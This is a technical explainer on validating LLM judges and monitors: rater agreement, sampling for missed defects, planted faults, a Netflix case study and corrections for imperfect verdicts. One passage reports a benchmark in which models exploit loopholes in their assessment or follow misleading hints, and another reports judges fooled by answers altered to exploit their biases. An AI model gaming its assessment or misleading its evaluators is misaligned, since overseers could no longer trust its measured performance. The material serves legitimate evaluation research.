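Raters practise before their labels count. For *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three people scored each of 1,994 answers by comparing it with a reference answer. The raters first studied examples with agreed scores, then did a pilot of 350 tasks. Supervisors checked every pilot task, and raters needed 80% accuracy to continue.

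Raters should work alone and without seeing the evaluator's verdict, because someone who knows that a conversation was flagged will look for a reason to agree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes this kind of blind labelling in detail. Two people labelled 120 runs of simulated airline and retail agents from tau2-bench. They saw the policy, the customer's situation, the full conversation and the tool calls that changed data, but not any automated verdict, the benchmark's own answer or the name of the agent's model.

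For each run, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it unchanged. The answers can differ. For example, an agent that gets proper confirmation and then changes the wrong item has followed the policy but mishandled the request.

Human raters need the right evidence as much as an LLM judge does. While preparing the raters' files, Im found that the software was cutting off long tool results, and fixed this before labelling began. The same kind of fault had already made a safety check in the study reject valid requests.

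The two raters disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs. They discussed each disagreement, agreed on a final label and wrote down the reason. One difficult point was whether an agent still has to carry out a confirmed request if the customer ends the conversation first. They decided that it does, and applied this rule to all seven runs where the question arose. Im also repeated the analysis using only the labels the raters had agreed on before discussing them, and the main results held. A remaining weakness is that one rater was Im, who designed the study, and the other was a colleague.

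The choice of raters can change the labels. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for documenting LLM judges, cites research on data from marginalised communities in which people familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with people who were not. At the shop, someone who processes returns might know of an exception for Christmas presents, while an outside rater would mark a reply mentioning it as a false promise.

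### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two raters, or a rater and an evaluator, give the same label. At the shop, an evaluator that flags nothing would score 99% on raw agreement, as it would on overall accuracy.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at random while keeping its usual rate for each label. For the evaluator that flags nothing, the chance that both sides choose "defect" is 0.01 × 0, and the chance that both choose "acceptable" is 0.99 × 1. P<sub>e</sub> is therefore 0.99, the same as P<sub>o</sub>, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

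The table adds the shop's evaluator, with its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.97.

| | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that flags nothing, on live traffic | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| The shop's evaluator, on live traffic | 96.8% | 95.3% | 0.32 |
| The shop's evaluator, on a test set with half defects | 88.5% | 50.0% | 0.77 |

Kappa ranks the evaluators sensibly on live traffic, but it also depends on prevalence. The last two rows describe the same evaluator, yet its kappa is 0.32 in one and 0.77 in the other, or "fair" and "substantial" on a common scale that Han and colleagues use. A kappa from a balanced test set should therefore not be compared with one from live traffic.

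The same thing can happen when two people label the same cases. Im's raters at first agreed on 65.0% of runs when judging whether the agent had followed the policy. They then met, decided to ignore mistakes that the agent had corrected by the end, and relabelled all the runs. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. It fell because both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of cases behind each, are more useful to the shop than any single measure of agreement.

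Correlation is also a poor substitute for agreement because it only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that is always too strict can still correlate almost perfectly with people. Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those agreed with individual raters about as closely as the raters agreed with one another, or more closely. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.801. The judges were given reference answers, so these results may be too optimistic for live traffic.

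### Finding the misses

If people label only flagged conversations, the shop can measure the evaluator's precision but not how many defective conversations it misses. To estimate that number, the shop also has to label some of the 96,230 conversations a day that the evaluator leaves unflagged, 200 of which are defective. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two misses, with about a one-in-eight chance of containing none.

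If the sample contains two misses, the best estimate is 192 misses a day. With 800 defects caught, that gives a sensitivity of 81%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 misses to about 690, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. At two minutes per conversation, this imprecise estimate takes 33 hours of reading. Finding 50 misses this way would mean reading about 24,000 conversations.

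*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a more efficient way to choose cases for labelling. The shop divides the conversations into groups, samples each group separately, and chooses suspicious cases more often. It then weights each labelled case by the number of conversations it represents.

For example, 6,230 of the unflagged conversations might have scores just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 misses. If raters label 500 of these and 500 of the other 90,000, they should find about 12 misses instead of two. Each miss they find in the high-scoring group counts as about 12.5 misses (6,230 ÷ 500), and each one in the other group counts as 180.

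The shop learns much more about the evaluator's mistakes from twelve examples than from two. The estimate of total misses improves less, with its standard error falling only from about 139 misses to 104, because a single miss found in the large group still adds 180 to the estimate. If the evaluator gives most of its misses very low scores, the method helps even less.

Customer complaints and a second evaluator can supply more misses, but the shop should keep these separate from its random sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, makes the same separation when studying user messages that depend on memory of earlier ones. It has 1,227 messages sampled without regard to whether they needed memory and 373 found by searching for messages that did. It calculates rates for ordinary traffic from the first group only. Including the second would overrepresent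 messages that need memory.

### Planted faults

The shop can also add defects on purpose. It takes a conversation that people have checked, changes the promised return period from 30 days to 60, and sees whether the evaluator flags the altered copy. Nobody has to label the copy, because the shop already knows what is wrong with it. Software engineers call this mutation testing and have long used it to find gaps in their tests.

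In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) applied the method to LLM judges that compare a diagram of a software system's main concepts with a written description. They planted 11 types of fault, one at a time, to produce 547 faulty diagrams. Six combinations of model and prompt caught 82.4% of the faults on average. The rate was 98% when the diagram contained a property from an unrelated subject, but 62% when a required property was missing. An overall detection rate therefore depends on how many of the planted faults are easy to detect.

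A judge can also catch planted faults by flagging everything. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex caught nearly the same share of planted faults, 86.6% and 87.1%, but experts upheld only 35.5% of the faults GPT-5-mini reported in unaltered diagrams, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The planted-fault test and the expert review gave the same order for 11 of the 15 possible pairs among the six combinations.

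The remedy is to subtract the evaluator's flag rate on the clean originals, as Mohammadi did in the support-desk experiment. The judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or escalation, but subtracting its flag rate on the clean originals left only 39 percentage points.

The test also needs enough clean cases. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. If 1% were faulty, as at the shop, its precision could be as low as about 19%.

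Planted faults can differ from natural ones in ways that are easy to miss. In some of Mohammadi's altered runs, the agent refunded one amount and told the customer another, because the software had kept the original reply. This mismatch gave a judge that could see the tool calls an extra clue. A real agent doing the same tasks stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

The difficulty of detecting planted faults also depends on which model writes them. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write flawed answers, then repeated part of the test with flawed answers written by Claude. Judges' accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower on Claude's answers, although the two sets were matched for subtlety. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same for most types of error. Planted faults are therefore better for comparing evaluators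 than for estimating how many defects an evaluator will catch in live traffic.

Planted faults also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. If the shop always makes its planted faults by contradicting the retrieved policy, it will never test the case where the assistant retrieves an old policy and repeats it faithfully.

### A complete case: the judge at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix built, tested and used an LLM judge. The judge checks short messages explaining why a title is recommended, for instance because it resembles a film the member has watched. Netflix's system generated hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, too many for people to read.

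Netflix's writing experts wrote the guidelines, which were used as instructions for human raters and as the first version of the judges' rubrics. Every explanation had to meet three criteria, each with its own judge. Netflix has not published them.

The first test set had about 900 labelled explanations. Experts wrote some as bad examples, a language model generated some as difficult cases, and others came from the explanation system itself. About 54% were failures, a much higher rate than the system normally produces, because Netflix wanted enough failures to measure how well the judges caught them. Every failure came with a written reason.

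Kong and colleagues count a good explanation as the positive, so their "specificity" is sensitivity here and their "recall" is specificity.

#### Tuning on verdicts and reasons

The judge gives a label and a reason. When the judge and a person both reject an explanation, another language model checks whether their reasons match. A further model then rewrites the rubric, using both the wrong verdicts and the right verdicts with wrong reasons. Netflix keeps the version with the best score on

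3 × sensitivity + specificity + agreement on reasons,

where the last term is the share of all bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the person. Sensitivity has three times the weight because members see a bad explanation that gets through, while the system can rewrite a good one that the judge rejects.

The judge's reason matters because it becomes the instruction for the rewrite. If the shop's judge rejected a false refund promise for being too curt, the assistant might make the same false promise more politely.

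Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that used only the verdicts, repeating the test on eight random splits of the data. On one criterion, adding reasons increased sensitivity more than verdicts alone did, but lowered specificity. On another, the original rubric was already so good that neither method made much difference. On the third, tuning on verdicts alone gave no improvement, while adding reasons improved all three measures. The paper reports these results as changes from the original rubric, so readers cannot tell how many bad explanations the final judge misses.

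People checked the judgements of the model that compares reasons on 300 pairs and agreed with 98.6% of them. Kong and colleagues point out that comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, so this figure is weak evidence of the main judge's accuracy. Both models also come from the same family and may share errors.

#### The gate and the weekly review

On live traffic, the system generates an explanation and the judge checks it. If the explanation fails, the system rewrites it using the judge's reason for rejecting it, up to three times, and drops it if it still fails. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed, at a cost of a few thousand dollars a week.

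In a test on 1,000 explanations, three strong models made most of their gains in the first three or four retries. A weaker fourth model stayed below a 50% pass rate even after 12. Some of the gain may come from the evaluator passing bad explanations on later attempts, and only human labels would show how much.

Each week, people reviewed about 300 explanations. The sample included some that passed at once, some that passed after a rewrite and some that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct. Netflix then scored the judge and each rater against that label. The judge passed if, on every measure,

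judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

This allows for weeks when the explanations are hard even for people, but one careless rater can lower the threshold enough for a poor judge to pass. If three raters caught 95%, 90% and 70% of the bad explanations, their average would be 85% and their standard deviation about 13 points, so a judge that caught only 59% would pass. On the other hand, each rater's own vote counts towards the majority label, so the raters score higher than they would against an independent label.

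The judge stayed within the band in every weekly sample during the five-week online test, including on new titles, so Netflix never had to use its procedure for retuning a judge that had fallen below the band.

Reading the explanations also revealed faults that the scores did not. Some comparisons between stand-up comedy specials relied on shared tags, although the shows came from very different cultures. Other explanations met every criterion but were still confusing. When a fault like these recurred, the experts changed the guidelines and retuned the judge.

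#### The online test

Netflix ran a five-week test with tens of millions of people, showing explanations to some mobile app users and none to a control group. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and the share of their sessions that ended with them playing something was 0.3% higher. Both increases are relative and statistically significant.

The test shows that the explanations had a small effect on viewing. It does not isolate the effect of the judge, because no group saw explanations that the judge had not checked, and those might have produced the same increase. Netflix also received no complaints about explanation quality, but few viewers would complain about one odd sentence.

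### Three comparisons of evaluators

#### Misses and false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' behaviour. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair are to the same task, but only one contains misbehaviour. Some of the misbehaving responses contain harmful advice or insecure code. In others, the model follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer or exploits a loophole in how its work will be assessed.

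Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively little but flagged more harmless responses. Part of the difference between models may therefore be strictness rather than ability. A team that switches to a judge that catches more defects should check its specificity before calling the switch an improvement.

The monitors' errors also depended on the type of misbehaviour. They missed fewer safety violations than any other type, but raised many false alarms on harmless responses in that category. In the category with misleading hints, they seldom flagged harmless responses but missed many cases where the model had followed a hint. When Yang and colleagues required the monitor to quote evidence, it missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. In Kumar and colleagues' groundedness tests,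 by contrast, requiring citations slightly reduced false complaints. The shop would have to test such an instruction on its own cases.

Training a monitor on one kind of fault did not help it detect others. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms. But it then missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model exploited a loophole, up from 49% before training. When trained on all the available data, the monitor still missed 70% of the loophole cases.

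The benchmark probably contains clearer examples than live traffic, because a loophole case counted only if two experts agreed that the model had exploited the loophole deliberately rather than made a mistake.

#### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

Im ran agents on 90 tau2-bench tasks, 2,160 runs in total, and evaluated each run in several ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and tool calls. Im also wrote a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the data when the task called for it and left the data alone when it didn't.

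The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. Repeating an assessment therefore tests a judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

The human labels help show which verdicts were wrong. In 11 of the 120 labelled runs, the agent changed data when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a flight that was not eligible for cancellation. The table below gives results for judges that saw the complete conversation.

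| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | Fully correct runs flagged, of 55 | Agreement with people on whether the request was handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 40 | 58% |
| Im's rule | 11 | 2 | 77% |
| The benchmark's scoring | 11 | 9 | 82% |

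The policy made almost no difference to the small model, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that the model flagged 73% of the fully correct runs. If the shop had tested that judge only on runs with defects, the judge would have looked excellent because the test would have missed these false alarms.

Im's rule did well partly because it used information that the judges lacked. The benchmark specifies whether each task calls for a change, but in a live service this has to be worked out. Im suggests specifying whether a change is needed for each type of request. That would be enough for a question about opening hours, which should never change an order. A cancellation request is harder, because the right action depends on the ticket or order. The rule also doesn't check whether a change was the right one, so it missed 25 runs in which the agent made a change when the task called for one, but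 with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

The study used judge models from only one provider and included only 11 forbidden changes. Other judges and prompts might do better. A live service could still use the rule alongside a judge wherever it can determine in advance whether a change is allowed.

#### Accuracy that depends on the kind of error

Li and colleagues asked seven judges to choose the better answer in each pair. The weaker answer had one planted error: an invented fact, faulty logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each type of error, because an overall figure can hide a weakness on one type.

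Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on a set of 139 hard pairs, at 76.3%. It chose correctly on 80.8% of the pairs with invented facts but 36.7% of those with missing qualifications. Guessing would give 50%, so it may have tended to choose the answer that left out the qualification. Llama-3.3-70B was the most accurate on missing qualifications, at 56.7%, but ranked fifth overall. There were only 30 such pairs, so the exact order of the judges is uncertain.

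The reply about returning headphones had this type of error. A shop that chose its judge by overall accuracy might get one that is poor at catching such errors.

Judges were also less accurate when answers contained features designed to mislead them. Li and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct choices, and on a version altered to exploit judges' biases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did well on the original pairs, but on the altered version their scores fell by an average of 47 and 11 percentage points respectively across the three measures the two sets shared. A customer seeking an improper refund has a reason to deceive the shop's evaluator, though most customers don't.

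All these tests involved choosing between two answers, so the percentages do not apply to a judge that passes or fails a single reply. The shop can still use the same approach, reporting separate results for omissions, false promises, long conversations and each language it supports.

### When competent people disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something. Most disagreements in the food-ordering study were of this kind, and a second look can settle them. Other disagreements come from a vague guideline, which the shop can rewrite. But some remain after competent people have read the same evidence and understood the same rule.

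Suppose a customer asks how to return a lamp and the assistant replies, "See the returns page." Three of five raters call this too brusque and two call it acceptable. The majority label is "defect", so an evaluator that passes the reply is scored as missing a defect, even though two of the five raters also accepted it. If the test set contains many such replies, the evaluator's measured sensitivity depends partly on which people rated them.

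Human raters often disagree in some kinds of work. In Delcourt and colleagues' study, pairs of trained raters agreed on only 65% of the judges' complaints before another person settled the differences. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. The scores from six raters differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4 for nearly half of 400 messages.

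Combining human ratings into one label can make a judge look better than the people who gave them. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of all the ratings but compare each person with other individuals. The median is a steadier target because one person's unusual score hardly affects it. He et al. made the comparison fairer by comparing each rater with the median of the others. On all three benchmarks, the best judge from the original study then agreed with the raters less closely overall than a typical person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The same correction would improve Netflix's weekly comparison.

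Comparing the judge with human raters only on disputed cases gives the judge another false advantage. Those cases were selected because these particular raters disagreed, so the raters are bound to score badly on them. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person who had played no part in choosing the cases, that person also seemed to outperform the other raters on one of the measures.

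Disagreement between human raters also limits how well a test can rank evaluators. When judging whether the agent followed the policy, Im's four main evaluators matched the final human labels 60% to 67% of the time. Always answering "compliant" would have matched 69% of the labels. The two raters often disagreed on this question, so Im does not rank the evaluators on it.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that forcing several reasonable ratings into one "gold" label can distort the test of a judge, and that how raters are asked for their ratings matters. The shop could let raters mark either verdict on a reply as acceptable, then calculate sensitivity and specificity on the clear cases and report the share of disputed cases separately. It should also keep each rater's original label, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote are different evidence about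 the evaluator.

For live use, the shop still has to decide how to handle brusque replies. Its customer-service manager can classify them as defects, and the raters and the evaluator can then apply that rule. Until someone decides, the shop has little reason to block a reply that two out of five of its raters would have sent.

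## Estimating the true failure rate from imperfect verdicts

The shop's evaluator flags 3.77% of conversations, but only 1% of all conversations are defective. A dashboard that reported the flagged rate as the failure rate would overstate failures nearly fourfold. It would also understate changes. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the flagged rate would rise only to 4.54%, an increase of about a fifth, because most flags are false alarms.

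If the shop knows the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, it can work back from the flagged rate to the true one.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Some flags are on defective conversations and the rest are on acceptable ones. If π is the true share of defective conversations, the flagged rate f is

f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

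Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the shop's figures, it gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0077 ÷ 0.77, which equals the true failure rate of 1%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the evaluator's flag rate on defective conversations minus its flag rate on acceptable ones. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

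The raw flagged rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true failure rate at which the flagged rate switches from too high to too low. For the shop's evaluator, this happens when 13% of conversations are defective.

#### Small errors in specificity

The correction above gives the true failure rate because the shop used the correct specificity. If the shop believed the specificity was 0.98, the estimate would be about 2.3%. If it believed 0.96, the estimate would be −0.3%, which is impossible. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. Using a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.80 would give an estimate of 1.15%, and using 0.90 would give 0.89%.

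Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, find the same imbalance in a related method. When failures are rare, errors in the judge's false-alarm rate cause most of the bias. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in the false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equally large error in sensitivity.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On the film dataset, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

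#### When the evaluator flags nothing

Suppose an evaluator that never raises false alarms checks 2,000 conversations and flags none. Even if it catches every defect, the true defect rate could be as high as 0.15% (with 95% confidence), or 150 defective conversations a day at the shop. If it catches only one defect in ten, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 a day. If it catches none, like the release gate in the food-ordering study, J is zero and the correction is undefined because it divides by J.

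*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in testing models. A sample of two thousand outputs typically contains no failures, so a developer can tell that failures are rare, but not how rare they are or whether further training made them rarer.

The shop's evaluator should wrongly flag about 60 of every 2,000 acceptable conversations. If it suddenly flagged none, it would most likely have stopped working.

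#### An interval for the corrected rate

A corrected rate is uncertain for three reasons: the shop has seen a limited number of verdicts, and it has estimated both sensitivity and specificity from limited labels. Lee and colleagues combine these in an approximate variance. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is

[f(1 − f)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m<sub>d</sub> + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m<sub>a</sub>] ÷ J²,

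where n is the number of conversations with only a verdict, and m<sub>d</sub> and m<sub>a</sub> are the numbers of labelled defective and acceptable ones. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors (the square root of the variance) on each side. Lee and colleagues also add one right and one wrong verdict to each labelled group, so that a perfect score on a few cases does not count as certainty.

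In their simulations with 200 labelled cases, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that treated the judge's verdicts as correct almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

For the shop, the last term in the brackets matters most. A test set of 50 defective and 50 acceptable conversations, about the size that Husain and Shankar recommend for checking a judge, would give an estimate of 1% plus or minus 6 percentage points. Collecting more defective examples would barely narrow the interval. The interval is narrowest when the shop labels about 42 acceptable conversations for every defective one.

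### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips sensitivity and specificity. The shop takes a random sample of its conversations, has people label them, and measures how far the evaluator's flagged rate is from the true rate in that sample. It then subtracts this error from the flagged rate on the rest of the traffic:

estimate = flagged rate on the rest − (flagged rate in the sample − defect rate in the sample).

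Suppose people label 2,000 random conversations and find 24 defects (1.20%). The evaluator flagged 19 of the defects and 71 acceptable conversations, 90 in all (4.50%). By chance, the sample contains about 12 more false alarms than usual. The evaluator flagged 3.77% of the rest of the traffic, so PPI estimates a defect rate of 3.77% − (4.50% − 1.20%) = 0.47%. This is less than half the true rate, and further from it than the 1.20% estimated from the human labels alone.

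PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the evaluator's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = defect rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate on the rest − flagged rate in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the evaluator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the λ that minimises the variance. When there is much more unlabelled traffic than labelled data, this λ is roughly the defect rate among flagged conversations minus the defect rate among unflagged ones. At the shop the difference is about 0.21, so PPI++ gives 1.20 + 0.21 × (3.77 − 4.50), or 1.05%.

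The small weight makes sense because a flagged conversation is only about 21 percentage points more likely to be defective than an unflagged one. PPI treats every surplus flag in the sample as a defect.

### How the methods compare

The first column of figures below gives each method's result for this unlucky sample. The other two give the approximate 95% margin of error expected from 2,000 random labels and 98,000 further verdicts, calculated with the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper. The last column assumes the same evaluator but with 30% of conversations defective.

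| Method | Estimate from the sample (true rate 1%) | Margin at 1% defective | Margin at 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.20% | ±0.44 points | ±2.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.23% | ±1.0 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI | 0.47% | ±0.78 points | ±1.3 points |
| PPI++ | 1.05% | ±0.40 points | ±1.2 points |

At the shop's defect rate, both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI give worse estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ does only slightly better than the labels alone, needing about 16% fewer labels for the same precision. When 30% of conversations are defective, all three methods beat the labels alone, and PPI++ needs roughly 63% fewer labels. An evaluator can therefore be useful for finding individual defects but add little to an estimate of how common they are.

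Lee and colleagues give a general condition under which the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate with smaller variance than the same number of human labels would. The condition is easiest to meet when about half the cases are defective and the judge is accurate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

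#### Simulations and real data

Chen and colleagues simulated judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, with true rates from 10% to 90% and about 20 to 200 human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, intervals from PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When both were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Intervals from all three methods generally contained the true rate at least as often as they should. The simulations did not cover defect rates as low as the shop's.

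They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models. The labels were people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons (41 to 49), and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. The table gives results for 90% intervals over 1,000 random choices of which votes to use as labels.

| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
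|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | Not useful, because of bias | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35–44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points | About 90% |

A Rogan-Gladen interval this wide is correct but almost useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0% and 100%. The PPI++ intervals are much narrower, but the judges seem to have added nothing to the human votes. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

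#### Using scores, or limits on the error rates

An evaluator's score contains more information than its verdict, because a reply that scores 0.95 is more suspicious than one that scores 0.51, even if both get the same verdict. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use labelled cases to fit a non-decreasing curve that converts each score into an expected label, then average the converted scores. On 9,999 Chatbot Arena pairs, the intervals from this method and from Rogan-Gladen both contained the true value about 95% of the time, but their margins were ±1.5 and ±13.5 points respectively.

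That advantage depends on the labelled cases having the same mix of classes as the traffic. The test cases were split about evenly between the two classes. When Landesberg and Narayan changed one class's share of the calibration set to 30% or 70%, their method was off by about 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed under one point.

When labels are scarce, one can also estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range. Shen and colleagues take that range from the human-labelled cases. This introduces a small bias but reduces the variance. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. Making separate estimates for cases where the judge was more confident and cases where it was less confident cut the error by up to about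 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

#### When the calibration set has a different defect rate

Rogan-Gladen's main advantage is that the labelled cases need not have the same defect rate as live traffic. Suppose the shop uses a calibration set that is half defective. The evaluator flags 41.5% of it, 8.5 points too few. PPI would add those 8.5 points to the live flagged rate and give about 12%. PPI++, with its weight chosen on the same set, would give about 20%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%, as long as sensitivity and specificity were the same in the calibration set and live traffic.

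PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the shop can label a fresh random sample of the traffic it wants to measure. Rogan-Gladen suits a shop that already has a calibration set whose defect rate differs from that of the traffic, if the set is large and J is well above zero. If defects are rare and the shop has a few thousand random labels, counting the defects among them is a good starting point.

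### Whether error rates carry over

Reusing one set of error rates for every month or every version of the assistant saves a lot of labelling, but the error rates can change even if the evaluator stays the same, because the conversations may become harder to judge. Suppose December's gift returns lower specificity from 0.97 to 0.96 while the true defect rate stays at 1%. The flagged rate rises to 4.76%, and a correction with the old specificity gives 2.3%, so the shop would think its defect rate had more than doubled.

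*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge had been right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The second result puts its specificity between about 91% and 99%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, but they cannot account for error rates that differ between groups of pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the same error rates apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

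#### Comparing two models with one set of error rates

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption directly. He compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates of that difference with Mistral Large as the judge:

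| Method | Estimated advantage for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the estimate worse and gave false confidence about which model was better. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09), and dividing by J magnified the effect of this difference. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated the difference between the two.

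Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates still put Qwen ahead with high confidence. The check may find no difference because there are too few labels to detect one.

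Labelling each side of a comparison separately can also leave too little data for a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting each side separately reduced an apparent difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With only 48 labelled cases per side, the interval around the corrected difference included zero, so the study could not establish a difference.

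#### Auditing a new month or system

Landesberg and Narayan propose labelling 50 to 200 cases from each new period or system and checking whether the average corrected score matches the average label. If it doesn't, the team should recalibrate or stop reporting an absolute rate. In their main test, the expensive labels came from GPT-5 and the cheap scores from GPT-4.1-nano. A calibration made on one assistant passed the check for three others, including a larger model and one with a changed prompt. It failed for an assistant told to be unhelpful, where the corrected scores overstated quality by 31 points on a 100-point scale.

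An audit of that size can detect a large shift like this one, but it would probably miss the shop's December problem. The shop would need to label about 2,500 acceptable conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.97 to 0.96. Passing the audit is also weak evidence of accuracy within subgroups, since errors on gift returns and ordinary returns could cancel out in the average. The next section covers a further problem, changes in the judge itself.

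### Testing against a failure limit

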